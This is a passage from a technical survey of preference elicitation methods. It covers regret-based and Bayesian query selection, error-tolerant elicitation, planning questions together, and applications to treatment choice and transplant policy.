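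*UCP-Networks* (2013) adds a second reason to stop: no query would reduce the regret by more than the query's cost. Like the robot's stopping rule, this one evaluates only one step ahead, so it can miss a pair of queries worth asking together.

### A guarantee that depends on every answer

Suppose a person with w = 0.9 picks C over A by mistake. The method then recommends C and reports a maximum regret of 0.05, but the person's actual regret is 0.56. Later answers can't reveal the mistake, because Boutilier and colleagues' strategies never include a query whose answer could contradict earlier ones.

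In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) measured how much wrong answers harm the results, using simulated people who answered 10% of queries wrongly. Each person had a favourite among 1,000 items. The table shows the average number of queries each method used and how often it found the favourite.

| Features | Current-solution queries | Bayesian method | Error-tolerant method |
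|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 queries, 60% | 12.1 queries, 97% | 10.7 queries, 100% |
| 4 | 7.8 queries, 34% | 17.9 queries, 99% | 22.2 queries, 100% |
| 5 | 11.9 queries, 34% | 26.5 queries, 97% | 30.4 queries, 97% |
| 6 | 16.7 queries, 28% | 35.9 queries, 100% | 35.9 queries, 100% |

The chance of getting this many correct answers in a row is 62%, 44%, 28% and 17%, so the regret-based method mostly succeeded when the person made no mistakes. The test is harsh on this method because it counts recommending the second-best item as a failure, even if the person would lose almost nothing.

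Escamocher and colleagues propose an error-tolerant method that draws 4,000 random weight vectors and counts how many of the person's answers each one contradicts. It treats a vector as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest. The next query compares items that score highest under many plausible vectors, and the questioning stops when the same item scores highest under all of them.

The method eliminates wrong vectors because they accumulate contradictions faster than the true one. With 10% errors, a vector that disagrees with the true weights on ten queries accumulates eight more contradictions on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The method needs no prior and took about 0.04 seconds per query, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 seconds for the Bayesian method. With four features, 25% errors and 10,000 vectors, it found the favourite 88% of the time. Escamocher and colleagues suggest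 allowing more than two extra contradictions when people make many mistakes.

### What an answer is worth

The Bayesian method in the table chooses queries by their expected value of information, which is the expected rise in the utility of the recommended item after the questioner hears the answer.

If w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the questioner initially recommends B, which has an expected utility of 0.600. If the person then chooses between A and C, the questioner recommends the chosen flat, which has an expected utility of 0.725, so the query is worth 0.125. Learning w exactly would raise the expected utility to only 0.729, so this one answer provides 97% of the benefit of knowing the person's tastes perfectly.

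Expected value of information can differ sharply from information gain. Once the person has chosen A over B, a query that halves the remaining interval still yields one bit. But A is the best flat in both halves, so the answer can't improve the decision and has no value.

Finding the most valuable query can take a lot of computation because the questioner has to work out the best recommendation after every possible answer to every candidate query. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) prove in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that the best query is also the best shortlist, meaning the set of items from which the person's choice has the highest expected utility.

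The flats show why this holds for error-free answers. If the query is A against B, the questioner would recommend A if the person prefers A, and C if the person prefers B. If the questioner offers A and C instead, the person picks the better of the two, which is at least as good as whichever flat the questioner would have recommended. The new query is therefore at least as valuable as the old one, and here its expected utility is 0.725 compared with 0.721.

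Shortlists are easier to optimise because each added item brings less benefit than the last, so picking items one at a time works well. A shop can show customers its best shortlist and learn as much of value from their choice as from any other query of the same size. Viappiani and Boutilier also give worst-case guarantees for people who make mistakes. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011) shows that the best shortlist is also the best query under minimax regret.

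*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) combines the two approaches. It keeps the current-solution strategy but averages each pairwise loss over the posterior instead of taking its worst value. With a uniform prior, the largest average pairwise loss for B is 0.064, compared with a worst case of 0.30, so a questioner with a tolerance of 0.1 would ask no questions.

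### Planning the questions together

These strategies pick one query at a time, which can work poorly for a questionnaire written in advance for everyone, because the best pair of questions may not include the best single question. For the flats, the best single query compares A with C. Adding either of the other two comparisons leaves a worst case of 0.05, because half of all people would answer the second question predictably. Comparing A with B and B with C instead settles the decision for everyone.

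*Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu, 2020) treats such problems with adjustable robust optimisation, which plans decisions in stages and guards against the worst case. The planner's first decisions determine what the planner will observe, whereas in earlier models, information arrived on a fixed schedule. In preference elicitation, the planner first decides which questions to ask, then decides what to recommend once the answers are in.

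Ten pairwise questions can be answered in 1,024 ways, and each might require a different recommendation. An approximation called K-adaptability selects only K recommendations in advance and uses the best of them once the answers are known. For the flats, preparing two recommendations, A and C, limits the loss to 0.05, and preparing all three reduces it to zero. Vayanos and colleagues applied the method to recommending kidney-allocation policies to policy-makers at the United Network for Organ Sharing, a US transplant organisation.

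### Ignoring what the decision doesn't need

Asking only about what matters to the decision saves the most queries when much of the utility function doesn't affect that decision. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study how a group can find a lottery over several options that every member accepts. Each member has a private minimum for expected utility and answers only "accept" or "reject" when offered a lottery. Learning exactly which lotteries one member accepts takes on the order of m·log(1/ε) queries, where m is the number of options and ε is the precision of the utilities.

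Their algorithm proposes a lottery and learns the full requirement only of someone who rejects it. In one of their examples, three people have these utilities:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Utility of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum accepted | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose the first proposal is option 2 for certain. Person 3 rejects it, and further queries show that this person needs at least a 12.5% chance of option 3. The next proposal gives option 3 that chance and option 2 the rest, but person 1 rejects it. After learning person 1's requirement, the algorithm can propose probabilities of 12.5%, 75% and 12.5% for options 1, 2 and 3, which everyone accepts. It never has to learn person 2's requirement.

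With n people and m options, a randomised version of the algorithm learns on the order of m³·log n people's requirements on average, or everyone's if that is fewer. For three options and 10,000 people, m³·ln n is about 250. The total number of queries still has to grow in proportion to n, because anyone the algorithm hasn't asked might object.

Choosing a treatment also requires knowing only part of a utility function. One drug for Parkinson's disease may reduce tremor but worsen memory, and outcomes differ between patients. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) measure a drug's effect by the probability that a clinician would prefer its outcome to that of the alternative drug in a similar patient. The drug is the better choice if this probability is above one half. They select the comparisons whose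 answers would tell them the most about this probability for the patients who need treatment.

They tested the rule on 2,000 partly synthetic patients with 13 symptoms and a simulated clinician. When the drugs differed mildly, the rule's typical error in the probability after 80 comparisons was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for a rule that targets the whole utility function, and its regret from choosing the wrong drug was about a quarter as large. When the drugs differed strongly, the errors were 0.04 and 0.14. When the drugs had nearly identical outcomes, the two rules did equally well. The targeted rule could still waste questions on whether the probability is 0.8 or 0.9, although the better drug is the same in both cases.

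Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for programs that learn a reward function from demonstrations. Under one of their rules, the program requests demonstrations that are informative about the reward, and under another it requests those that are informative about its regret in each situation. Suppose that in one situation the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. A demonstration there might help to show which value is correct, but it wouldn't change what the program should do.

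In a grid of 100 squares with random rewards and only two starting points, the regret-directed rule brought the program's regret to zero by the 50th demonstration when it also weighted each square by how often the program would visit it. Without that weighting, it did much worse, as did the reward-directed rule, so the advantage came from ignoring squares the program would rarely reach. In a smaller grid where every square was an equally likely starting point, the two rules did about equally well.

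### When new options may appear

A change in the list of options can reopen a settled decision. Suppose the person has chosen A over B, which makes A certain to be the best of the three flats. Then a new flat comes on the market with scores of (0.7, 0.7). The new flat is better than A if w is below 5/7, which the earlier answer leaves possible. The minimax regret rises from 0 to 0.1, and the questioner needs another answer.

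Learning w in advance avoids this. After ten error-free halvings, the midpoint of the interval is within 1/2048 of w. If scores run from 0 to 1, an error of that size changes the utility gap between two flats by at most 1/1024, so the questioner could choose from any future list of flats and lose at most 0.001 in utility. With more features, narrowing all the weights takes more queries, so learning them in advance is more worthwhile when there will be many decisions or when the person may be hard to reach later.

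In their study of heart-transplant policy, Zilberstein and colleagues chose to learn all the weights because the feasible policies will change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. They assumed linear utility to avoid the exponential bound for arbitrary increasing utilities. They asked people to compare the results of whole policies on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Many earlier studies instead asked which of two patients should receive an organ.

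The 26 participants each answered between 17 and 74 queries, with an average of 40. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further random queries, or 80% when the researchers left out answers of "too close to call". For participants who had explained their choices in words, the weights correctly predicted 82% of answers, compared with at most 79% for language models that were also given the explanations.

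Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. In simulations based on US transplant data from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the existing policy. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 92% without using the weights at all. The new policy also did better than the existing one on five of the six measures, and worse only on how far hearts have to travel. Anyone who gives little weight to distance would therefore prefer it, so choosing between these two policies required very little information about the participants' weights. The weights mattered more in choosing between the new policy and the simple one, which gained slightly more life years but gave fewer transplants to disadvantaged patients.

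Stored weights are useful only while people's preferences stay the same. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* simulated people whose moral preferences changed after they had answered some of the queries. With few features, a Bayesian method that chose its queries adapted quickly and soon overtook random selection. With many features and a drastic change, it did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, because it still used the outdated answers to choose new queries.
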